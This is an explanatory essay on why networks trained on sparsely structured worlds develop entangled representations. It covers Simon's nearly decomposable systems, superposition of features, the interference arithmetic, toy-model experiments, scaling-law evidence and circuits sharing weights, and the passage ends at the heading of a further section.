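# Why a sparsely structured world can still yield densely entangled neural network representations

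## What it means for a world to be sparse and a network to be entangled

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the function on examples and adjusts those numbers slightly each time, until the outputs come close to the right answers. Language models learn this way to predict the next word of a text, and other networks learn to predict the weather or the shape of a protein. The trained network may predict very well, but training doesn't tell us what each number does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by dividing it into parts and finding what each part does.

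Many of the systems that networks learn to predict have a simple division into parts, most of which have little to do with one another. A network's own parts often do not follow this division. Instead, one unit reacts to several unrelated things, and one connection serves several unrelated purposes. Asking why this happens, and whether anyone can recover the original division, requires care with the words "sparse" and "entangled", which researchers use in more than one sense.

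### Simon's building

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the classic account of systems with weakly linked parts, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

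Simon wrote the building down as a matrix. Each entry gives the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference between them, and a dash means that they share no wall. For a building a little smaller than his, with three rooms of two cubicles each, the matrix might look like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 2 | – | – | – |
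| A2 | 100 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| B1 | 2 | – | – | 100 | 1 | – |
| B2 | – | 1 | 100 | – | – | 2 |
| C1 | – | – | 1 | – | – | 100 |
| C2 | – | – | – | 2 | 100 | – |

All the strong couplings are in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. In any system with a matrix like this, each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only through aggregates over long periods. Once the temperature in every room has settled, the two weak links between rooms A and B act as a single link of strength 3, and so do the two between B and C. Three thermometers and two coefficients can then replace six thermometers and seven coefficients.

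Simon conceded that very few conceivable matrices have this structure, but thought that systems with it are common in nature, partly because complex things that grow out of stable sub-assemblies have time to evolve and others do not. He also proposed an "empty world hypothesis", on which "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so an adequate description can omit nearly all possible interactions. He knew of exceptions, such as consumers, who link strongly to almost every sector of an economy. He left open how much of the pattern comes from the observer, since systems without this structure might escape our understanding. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) is less cautious and takes near-decomposability as grounds for confidence that we can understand complex things.

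Research on causality has an idea similar to Simon's. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes structural causal models, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes, called its "parents", and independent noise. If the model is drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its effect, a sparse world has few arrows. The joint probability of all the variables is then a product of small factors, P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ), with one factor for each mechanism.

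### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. The layer's list of outputs for one input is its activation vector, and its weights form a weight matrix with one row for each neuron. A layer with ReLU turns an input x into the activation vector h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the weight matrix and b is the list of constants.

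Researchers who interpret a network look for features, which differ from the parts an engineer builds. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether the text is French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that features are hard to define satisfactorily, and they treat each feature as having a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. The activation vector is then the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. For example, if a layer of two neurons represents two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their values are 3 and 1, the activation vector is 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (4, 2).

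A circuit is a small computation inside the network, made of some features and the weights that connect them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe one that closes a quotation in Python code. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another registers whether it was single or double, and a later component looks back at both and produces the matching mark. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models.)

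### Three things called sparse

A world can be sparse in its causal links, with each variable depending directly on only a few others. It can also be sparse in its active causes, as when a page of text covers only a handful of thousands of possible subjects. A network can be sparse in its weights, with most of them exactly zero. These properties are often discussed together, but none implies another.

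Simon's building has few causal links, but every part of it is always active, because every cubicle has a temperature at every moment. Rare diseases are the reverse, with few present at once but many links. A patient has one or two out of several thousand, yet each disease may shift nearly every value on a blood test, and a table linking diseases to blood values would be almost full.

A sparse world also doesn't require a network with sparse weights. A network can predict the building's temperatures perfectly even if none of its weights is zero, and *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) notes that dense weight matrices and dense activation vectors are the norm in standard networks. Conversely, a network with sparse weights can model a world with many causal links and many active causes. Suppose there are 1,024 causes, all active, and 1,024 effects, each of which is a sum of all the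 causes with its own pattern of plus and minus signs. That makes about a million causal links. For suitable sign patterns, a ten-layer network can compute every effect exactly using the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, in which each neuron adds or subtracts just two numbers from the previous layer. Only 20,480 of the network's roughly ten million possible weights are nonzero.

A network can also have many nonzero weights even when only a few of its parts are active for each input. A mixture-of-experts network sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, but Gao and colleagues class it as dense because almost all its weights are nonzero. In their own models, they used separate rules to make the weights and the activations sparse. In the sparsest, about one in 1,000 weights and one in four activations are nonzero.

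Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made some of the activations sparser. But networks can also have sparse activations without sparse weights. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discusses trained networks in which most neurons output zero on most inputs, and rules out both extreme weight sparsity and neurons that never fire as the cause. From here on, sparse activation means that only a few of many possible features or circuits are active on any one input.

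### Entangled activations, entangled weights

Activations are entangled when individual neurons do not correspond to individual features. The two-neuron layer above is a mild case. Its first neuron outputs the sum of the two features and its second outputs their difference, so neither neuron gives the value of either feature. Anyone who knows the two directions can still recover both values exactly, since half the sum of the outputs is 3 and half their difference is 1. Entanglement is worse in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons and their directions have to overlap.

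*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes the problem for weights, which is that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Suppose one circuit needs a connection of strength 0.5 between two neurons and another needs 0.2 between the same two. The network stores only the sum, 0.7, and the two contributions can't be recovered from it. Setting the weight to zero to see what it does would damage both circuits.

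Moving to larger units does not obviously help. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text, also respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. It concludes that networks do not naturally decompose into the components their designers gave them.

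### From a sparse world to a readable network

A network that predicts a world with a sparse description can still be entangled. Even if a good predictor must capture that world, it does not follow that the predictor has a modular layout that a person could read.

The premise about good predictors is hard to dispute. It is nearly a truism for a network that outputs probabilities for what happens next, because a function that gives the right probabilities is already a model of what happens next. Agents output actions, so the premise needs a proof for them, which *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supplies. The paper considers an agent that receives goals made up of up to n sub-goals in sequence and reaches each goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable probability. When the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, its choice shows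 which is more likely to succeed. From enough choices, one can work out the probability P of any single transition in the environment, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P = 0.5 and the agent does 90 percent as well as possible on goals with n = 51 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.1. With 501 sub-goals, this bound falls to about 0.03.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and the theorem's original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, though randomized agents yield a less accurate model. More importantly, the proof uses only the agent's choices, so it holds for any architecture, even a gigantic lookup table.

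A network trained to predict a sparse world can still be entangled, because training constrains the network's outputs but does not, by itself, constrain how its parts are laid out.

Suppose a network forecasts the temperatures of Simon's building, and its middle layer has three neurons that hold the room temperatures T_A, T_B and T_C. We could change the weights going into that layer so that the neurons hold T_A + T_B, T_B + T_C and T_A + T_C instead, and change the weights coming out of it to undo the mixing. For instance, subtracting the second sum from the first, adding the third and halving the result gives T_A. Every forecast would stay the same, but no neuron would correspond to a single room. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that, in a layer without a function such as ReLU, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix M and the next weights by the inverse of M gives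 an identical model with different axes.

A ReLU makes this harder because it acts on each neuron separately. It encourages features to line up with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that they will. In the building example, the ReLU would have no effect, since sums of positive temperatures are positive. Negative mixtures can also be preserved, but this requires extra width. Any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so two neurons can represent it.

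Choosing a layout means choosing how to divide the state into modules as well as choosing axes. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that moves around a grid. A model of a ten-by-ten grid can use two modules of ten states each, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, or a single module with a state for each of the hundred squares. Both versions make identical predictions. The paper shows how to build the large module from the small ones, then takes up the harder task of finding modules inside a "seemingly entangled world model."

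*Towards Causal Representation Learning* illustrates entanglement in a statistical model with weather stations in Austria, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. A causal model stores the distribution of altitudes, P(A), and how temperature depends on altitude, P(T|A). A reversed model stores P(T) and P(A|T) instead. Since P(A)P(T|A) = P(T)P(A|T), both models give every station the same probability, and no amount of Austrian data can distinguish them. In Switzerland, the altitudes are distributed differently but the physics is the same, so the causal model needs a change only to P(A). The reversed factorization is called entangled because the same shift generally changes both of its factors.

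The Swiss stations also suggest the best defence of the argument. If training data come from many countries, a model that keeps the mechanisms separate may have less to relearn. A limit on model size could also favour separation, since two ten-state modules take up less room than one hundred-state module. So a good predictor may well turn out modular in particular cases, but that conclusion requires an extra assumption about what training favours. Researchers who want sparse mechanisms often build that preference into training themselves. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a common method, which adds to the prediction error a penalty on the summed strength of all the links between the learned variables.

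### Four questions about recovery

The world's sparse structure may still be recoverable from an entangled network. But "recoverable" can mean several things, and researchers who disagree about recoverability are sometimes answering different questions.

Information about a variable is present in a network if some function of the activations returns the variable's value. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a much stronger condition, under which a simple model of the world, computed from the network's internal state, completely determines the network's output. According to the paper, this is unlikely for ChatGPT and possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks. Presence alone is easier to achieve, but information can be present without being usable. In an example from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020),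 intercepted messages in cipher carry a great deal of information about an enemy's plans, but without the key they are of little use to a reader with limited computing power.

Statisticians call a decomposition identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from relabelling and rescaling. Often they allow several. Suppose that regions with more storks have more births. Storks might cause births, births might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and observation alone cannot tell us which explanation is right without further assumptions. Likewise, someone who sees only the middle layer of the building network has no grounds for preferring three room temperatures to three sums of pairs of those temperatures without an assumption about what the right variables look like.

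A simple description of a trained network may exist but take too much computation to find. Simon illustrates this kind of difficulty with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. Blind search takes fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the search takes about five hundred. The combination is the same in both cases, but the clicks let the burglar find its numbers one at a time. Trained networks may give few such signals that part of an answer is right. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies tasks such as finding, for a given network and input, at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on that input by themselves. Many such tasks are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with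 the size of the network. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and many of the tasks are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be easier. The paper also identifies more modest tasks that are tractable, such as finding a set of neurons that suffices for a behaviour and includes one neuron known to be indispensable, though the set may also contain unneeded neurons.

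A decomposition can be accurate and sparse but still not help a person understand the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the extreme case for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. If the list is long enough, every data point gets its own entry, and the description is as long as the data. Even a short description may be in unfamiliar terms. A small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, used a method built on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a schoolchild would. The researchers who analyzed it understood the method only in retrospect.

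## How many rare features share a few dimensions

A layer can become entangled because it has too few neurons. A text may mention any of a vast number of people, places and subjects, while a language model has perhaps a few thousand dimensions to represent them. Superposition lets feature directions overlap, so a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons. It works better when the features occur less often.

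### Local and distributed codes

The simplest code gives each feature its own neuron. Neuroscientists jokingly call such neurons "grandmother cells", after an imagined cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the best-known real candidate, a human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

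A distributed code represents each item as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed this idea for artificial networks in the 1980s, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites Hinton's 1984 work for it. A distributed code can represent more items than a local code, which gives each item its own neuron. Ten on/off neurons can represent ten items in a local code, but 1,024 if every pattern of ons and offs stands for a different item. However, a code this dense can represent only one item at a time, because the patterns of two items, added together, may look like a third.

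Superposition is intermediate between a local code and a distributed code. Each feature has its own direction, as in a distributed code, and several features can be present at once, as in a local code. This works only if few features are present at the same time.

### Reading one feature among many

Suppose a layer of m neurons represents n features, with values f₁, …, fₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ, each of length 1. The activation vector is the sum

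h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

To read feature i, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ), where the sum runs over all the other features j.

The sum is the interference. The overlap wᵢ · wⱼ is 0 if two directions are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. A layer with m neurons can have at most m perpendicular directions, so if n is larger than m, some of the overlaps must be nonzero. The two-neuron layer with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) is not in superposition because, although its neurons mix the features, the directions are perpendicular and the features don't interfere.

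Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition by representing three colours in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has an overlap of −1/2. For pure red of brightness 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the right answer. If red and green are both at full brightness, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves red and green at half strength. With all three at full brightness, the directions cancel and the activation vector h is zero, as it is for black, so no readout can distinguish white from black.

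### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, with two on/off features and a single neuron. The features have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If each feature is on 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, there are four cases:

| f₁ | f₂ | How often | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
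|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. In general, if each feature is on with probability p, both are on with probability p², and each reading is then off by 1. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². An on/off feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of its variance that the reading fails to explain is

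p² / (p(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p),

or about 1 percent when p = 0.01. As the features become rarer, this share goes to zero.

A linear readout does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which is 0.51 when only f₁ is on and −0.49 when only f₂ is on. It makes a large error whenever either feature appears, and it leaves half the variance unexplained however rare the features are. Losing half the variance of each feature is no better in total than keeping one feature and discarding the other. Shi and colleagues show more generally that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, a linear readout loses at least as much as discarding n − m of the features would, whatever directions the features are given. Overlap helps only if a nonlinearity such as a ReLU can remove the interference.

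The alternative to sharing the neuron is to give it to f₁ and always report f₂ as off. This produces an error of 1 whenever f₂ is on, so the mean squared error is p. With sharing, the mean squared error summed over both features is 2p². At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a fiftyfold improvement. Sharing does better because it produces errors only when both features are on at once, which for rare features happens much less often than f₂ being on.

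Overlap therefore causes little interference when features are rarely active. Rare diseases are good candidates for superposition, since a patient has so few of them at once. The temperatures in Simon's building are poor candidates because they are always present, so any two that shared a dimension would always interfere. A world can be sparse in Simon's sense without a network benefiting from superposition.

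Rarity alone is not quite enough. If two rare features always appeared together, h = f₁ − f₂ would always be zero and the network would lose both.

### How many directions fit

A wide layer can represent far more than two features per neuron because high-dimensional spaces contain many nearly perpendicular directions. For any fixed limit on how much the directions overlap, the number that fit grows exponentially with the layer's width.

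A standard argument uses random directions in m dimensions, with each entry set to 1/√m or −1/√m by coin flip. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−ε²m/2), which is small enough that about e^(ε²m/4) directions can all stay within ε of perpendicular to one another. For a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, since doubling the width squares the number. The guarantee is of no use in narrow layers. For 1,000 dimensions it gives only 12 directions, even though 1,000 perfectly perpendicular ones are available.

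There is also a floor under the overlaps. The Welch bound states that among n directions in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, so the three colours are as far apart as they can be. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m and hardly depends on n. With 1,000 dimensions, it is about 0.03 for either a million or a billion features.

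Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If k other features are active with values near 1, and their overlaps with a given direction in m dimensions are around 1/√m with random signs, the interference is typically about √(k/m). With 4,096 dimensions, 40 active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a readout can easily distinguish from a feature at full strength. If 4,096 features are active, the interference is as large as the signal. Interference depends mostly on how many features are active at once and only weakly on how many exist, although the exact limit depends on the readout and on whether it may fail on some rare combinations of features.

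A network could store information without using directions, because a single number with enough digits can encode any amount of it. Shi and colleagues note that width alone limits the number of distinguishable messages only if the numbers have finite precision. But a network would have to unpack those digits before using them. Elhage and colleagues show that networks with several layers can do this, but expect it to be inefficient because most of a network's computation consists of multiplying and adding.

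### What small trained networks do

None of this arithmetic shows that training finds such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input was a list of n feature values. A feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tried to restore it:

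h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, which the network also uses to read the features back. Training minimized the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance. Elhage and colleagues varied the features' importance and how often they were active.

Networks with five dimensions were trained on 20 features of steadily decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the networks represented each of the five most important in its own dimension and left out the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, superposition appeared as features became rarer, first among the less important features and then, as activity became sparser still, among the most important ones. In the earliest arrangements, pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite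 directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to see when a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or disappears. They varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other, and the features' chance of being active from 1 down to 0.01. When both features were usually active, the more important one took the whole dimension. When they were rare and similar in importance, they shared it. The changes between the three layouts (either feature alone, or both sharing) were abrupt because the layout with the lowest calculated error switches where two error curves cross, even though each layout's error varies smoothly with sparsity and importance.

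Larger networks produced unexpectedly regular shapes. In one experiment, 400 equally important features competed for 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature received, as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Two opposite directions of length 1 get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. Three directions at 120 degrees get 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. In the trained networks, the fractions clustered at such values: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Features belonging to different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces and did not interfere at all.

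The ReLU explains part of this pattern. When features are rare, most non-empty inputs have just one active feature. Negative interference then causes no error, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so directions that point away from one another work well. In a pentagon, there is still some positive interference between neighbours. The trained networks reduced it with a slightly negative constant b, which cuts off small positive values, and made up for the lost signal with longer feature vectors.

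The arrangement of features retains some of the world's structure, because which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Features that never appeared at the same time tended to end up in opposite directions. Features that always appeared together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there was not. When space was very short, the network kept only a single direction for their combined strength and lost the difference between them.

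Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were "too elegant to be true" for real networks, and later work supports them. The finding that sparsity leads features to share dimensions has held up in quite different models.

### The fourth-moment threshold

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses "capacity" for the same fraction of a dimension as Dᵢ. The capacities of all the features add up to at most m, so training should allocate capacity where it reduces the error most. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the error less than the last, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If each increase reduces the error more than the last, it is best to give each feature either a full dimension or none, so that no features share.

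Which of these holds depends on the fourth moment of the features' values. Scherlis and colleagues study a network that has to output a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average fourth power of such a feature, k, is its kurtosis, which is large when most of the variation comes from a few extreme values. It equals 3 for a bell curve. The expected error is

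(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features.

The first term penalizes features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalizes overlap. As k grows, the penalty for neglecting a feature grows relative to the penalty for overlap. Scherlis and colleagues show that sharing dimensions can be optimal only if k is greater than 3.

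Rarer features have higher kurtosis, k. If a feature is active with probability p and rescaled to have variance 1, its kurtosis is that of its active values divided by p. For active values distributed uniformly around zero, k = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than 60 percent of the time. Let λ be the importance above which a feature gets a dimension to itself. Features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, and the network does not represent features below that range. The range is narrow when p is just below 0.6 and widens as p falls. At p = 0.5, it runs from 0.77λ to λ. At p = 0.01, it runs from about 0.01λ to λ, so features that differ ninetyfold in importance can all share dimensions.

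The number 3 is specific to this error function and may not apply to others. The features that share dimensions form one large block, in which each feature interferes with many others, whereas those in the earlier experiments formed small polygons and polyhedra. This difference matters for interpreting the network, because a suitable choice of axes leaves each neuron with only a few features to represent when the blocks are small, but no choice of axes does that for one large block.

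### Thousands of identical features

The polygons and tetrahedra came from networks in which only a handful of directions interact. Language models presumably have very many features, with dozens or more active at a time. Guo, Liu and Gore studied this case in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (2026) by training the network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

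In narrow networks, the features split into two groups. Some had directions of substantial length, and the rest had almost none, although all the features had identical statistics. As the width increased, more features joined the represented group, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. If E is the average number of active features, this critical width grows in proportion to

E log(n/E).

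For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives about 265, before multiplying by a moderate constant. Doubling the number of features while keeping 50 active raises the result by only 13 percent, while doubling the number of active features instead raises it by 74 percent.

Well below the critical width, the error comes mostly from features that the network has dropped, and it grows in proportion to E and barely changes with extra width. Well above the critical width, the error comes from interference, grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m. The E and E² scaling corresponds to the p and p² in the two-feature example, where dropping a feature causes error whenever it occurs and sharing a dimension causes error when the features coincide.

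Superposition occurs on both sides of the comparison, since even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues give a short proof that a layout without overlap is never the best one for rare, independent features. If m features lie on m perpendicular directions, one more can be added opposite to any of them. This removes error proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, and adds error proportional to p², so it always reduces the total error when p is small enough.

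Real features vary in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made frequency decline gradually from the most common feature to the rarest, the common features gained directions first and received a larger share of the space. The rarest features were represented only in wider networks. A narrow network may therefore not represent a rare feature at all, in which case no method could recover it from that network.

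### Do language models work this way?

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence for superposition, since such neurons also appear in layers with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Estimating how many features a layer represents is more informative. Bereska and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, by measuring how evenly the activity is spread over the directions it finds. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of those shares. This number is 100 for a hundred equally active directions, but only slightly above 1 if one of the hundred accounts for nearly all the activity.

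In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In networks that Bereska and colleagues had compressed after training on algorithmic tasks, the effective number of features never exceeded the number of neurons. They attribute this to the lack of sparsity in the inputs, which would fit the theory. For a language model, the measure's accuracy depends on how good the autoencoder is, and nobody has a list of the true features to check it against.

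The way language models improve with size provides further evidence. Their loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Most explanations appeal to the statistics of the data. If the frequencies of skills or facts follow a power law, and larger models learn rarer ones, the loss will follow a power law too. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that interference could produce the same pattern. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m. The squared error from interference should also fall as 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve it.

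Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of Elhage and colleagues' network, using weight decay, which affects the size of the weights, to control how strongly the features overlapped. With strong superposition, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. But when frequency dropped steeply from common features to rare ones, the exponent depended on the frequencies.

They then examined four families of openly available language models, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. In each model, they studied the final matrix, which converts the activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Its rows overlapped as the theory of strong superposition predicts, and token frequencies were in the range where the loss should fall as 1/m, where m is the width. They fitted the width-dependent part of the loss to 1/m^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, which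 means that doubling the width removes about 47 percent of that part, compared with the predicted 50 percent.

This is a good match for such a simple argument, but the fitted exponent is below 1 by more than twice the stated uncertainty, and the prediction is only approximate. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for a similar small network and counts that as agreement with the same theory. If values from 0.9 to 1.3 all count as support, an exponent near 1 does little to rule out other explanations.

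Width is also hard to isolate, because developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the effects by writing the loss as

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and a, b and c are constants. The formula fits the Pythia models, a family of open language models, but Liu and Gore acknowledge that the evidence there is weaker for width and depth than for training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. In another family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the data cannot separate the two terms at all. They describe the idea that these exponents hold across architectures and data as a hypothesis.

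The largest gap in the evidence is between tokens and features. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a model a few thousand dimensions, so if every token has a direction in the final matrix, some must overlap. This overlap is little evidence of whether the middle layers store features like "this text is French" or "this person is lying" in the same way. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support an interpretation of the final matrix but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether the measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the model's width or the statistics of the features change.

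Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka's distillation experiments, which Guo and colleagues cite in support of their theory, come closer to such a test. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. In networks below a critical width, the loss levelled off at a floor, which they attribute to discarded features. The critical width scaled as E log(n/E).

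## How many small circuits share one set of weights

A network's activations change with every input, but its weights stay the same, so one set of weights has to serve everything the network can compute, including computations the current input doesn't use. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) based an early philosophical argument on this fact in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a network to judge whether sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. The network received each proposition in coded form through 16 inputs, and had four hidden neurons and one output. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two propositions outside its training set, accepting that cats have legs and rejecting that cats have scales.

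Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of the network that stored "Dogs have fur". Every answer depended on many weights, and every weight helped encode many propositions. They then trained a second network on the first network's sixteen propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nothing in the differences corresponded specifically to the added proposition.

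Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like their network, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive them do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way. On the common-sense view, beliefs are separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and a given belief may or may not play a part in a given inference. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to look for such a fact about their network. Frances Egan objects, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, that a theory can fail to vindicate common sense without showing it to be false. For example, tables and chairs exist even though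 quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday ideas about them.

Earlier in the argument, Ramsey and colleagues infer that since every weight helps with many propositions, no part of the network represents any one of them. This is the important step for interpreting networks. But a part could also be a pattern spread over many weights, an objection they discuss themselves. An explicit construction now shows how such patterns can work.

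### From storing to computing

A network can compute in superposition as well as store features in superposition. When it computes this way, its circuits share neurons and weights, so it can run more circuits than would fit in separate blocks of neurons.

Suppose a network has to recognize the names of eight athletes, including Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, and reject mixtures such as Peyton Ruth. One neuron per athlete would be enough. Each neuron would add 1 for the first name and 1 for the last name, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so that it fires only if both names are present.

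Six neurons are enough if the athletes share them. Each athlete gets a binary code from 000 to 111, and each digit gets two neurons, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The neuron for "first digit is 0" computes the same sum as before, but for all four athletes whose codes begin with 0. If both names belong to the same athlete, their codes agree in every digit and three neurons fire. Otherwise, at most two fire. An output that adds up the six neurons and applies a threshold of 2.5 is therefore always right, although no single neuron can identify an athlete. The same method handles 64 athletes with twelve neurons, provided that only one name appears at a time.

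Training can also produce circuits that share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), separate circuits would need two neurons per input. When the inputs were sparse, the network used the same neurons for multiple inputs. Shi and colleagues describe one pattern that made this possible, in which one neuron raises an output it shouldn't affect and another pushes that output below zero, where a final ReLU removes the error.

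The circuits in these networks share weights in only one step. Circuits in a deep network have to pass their results through many layers, which is much harder.

### A network made of many circuits

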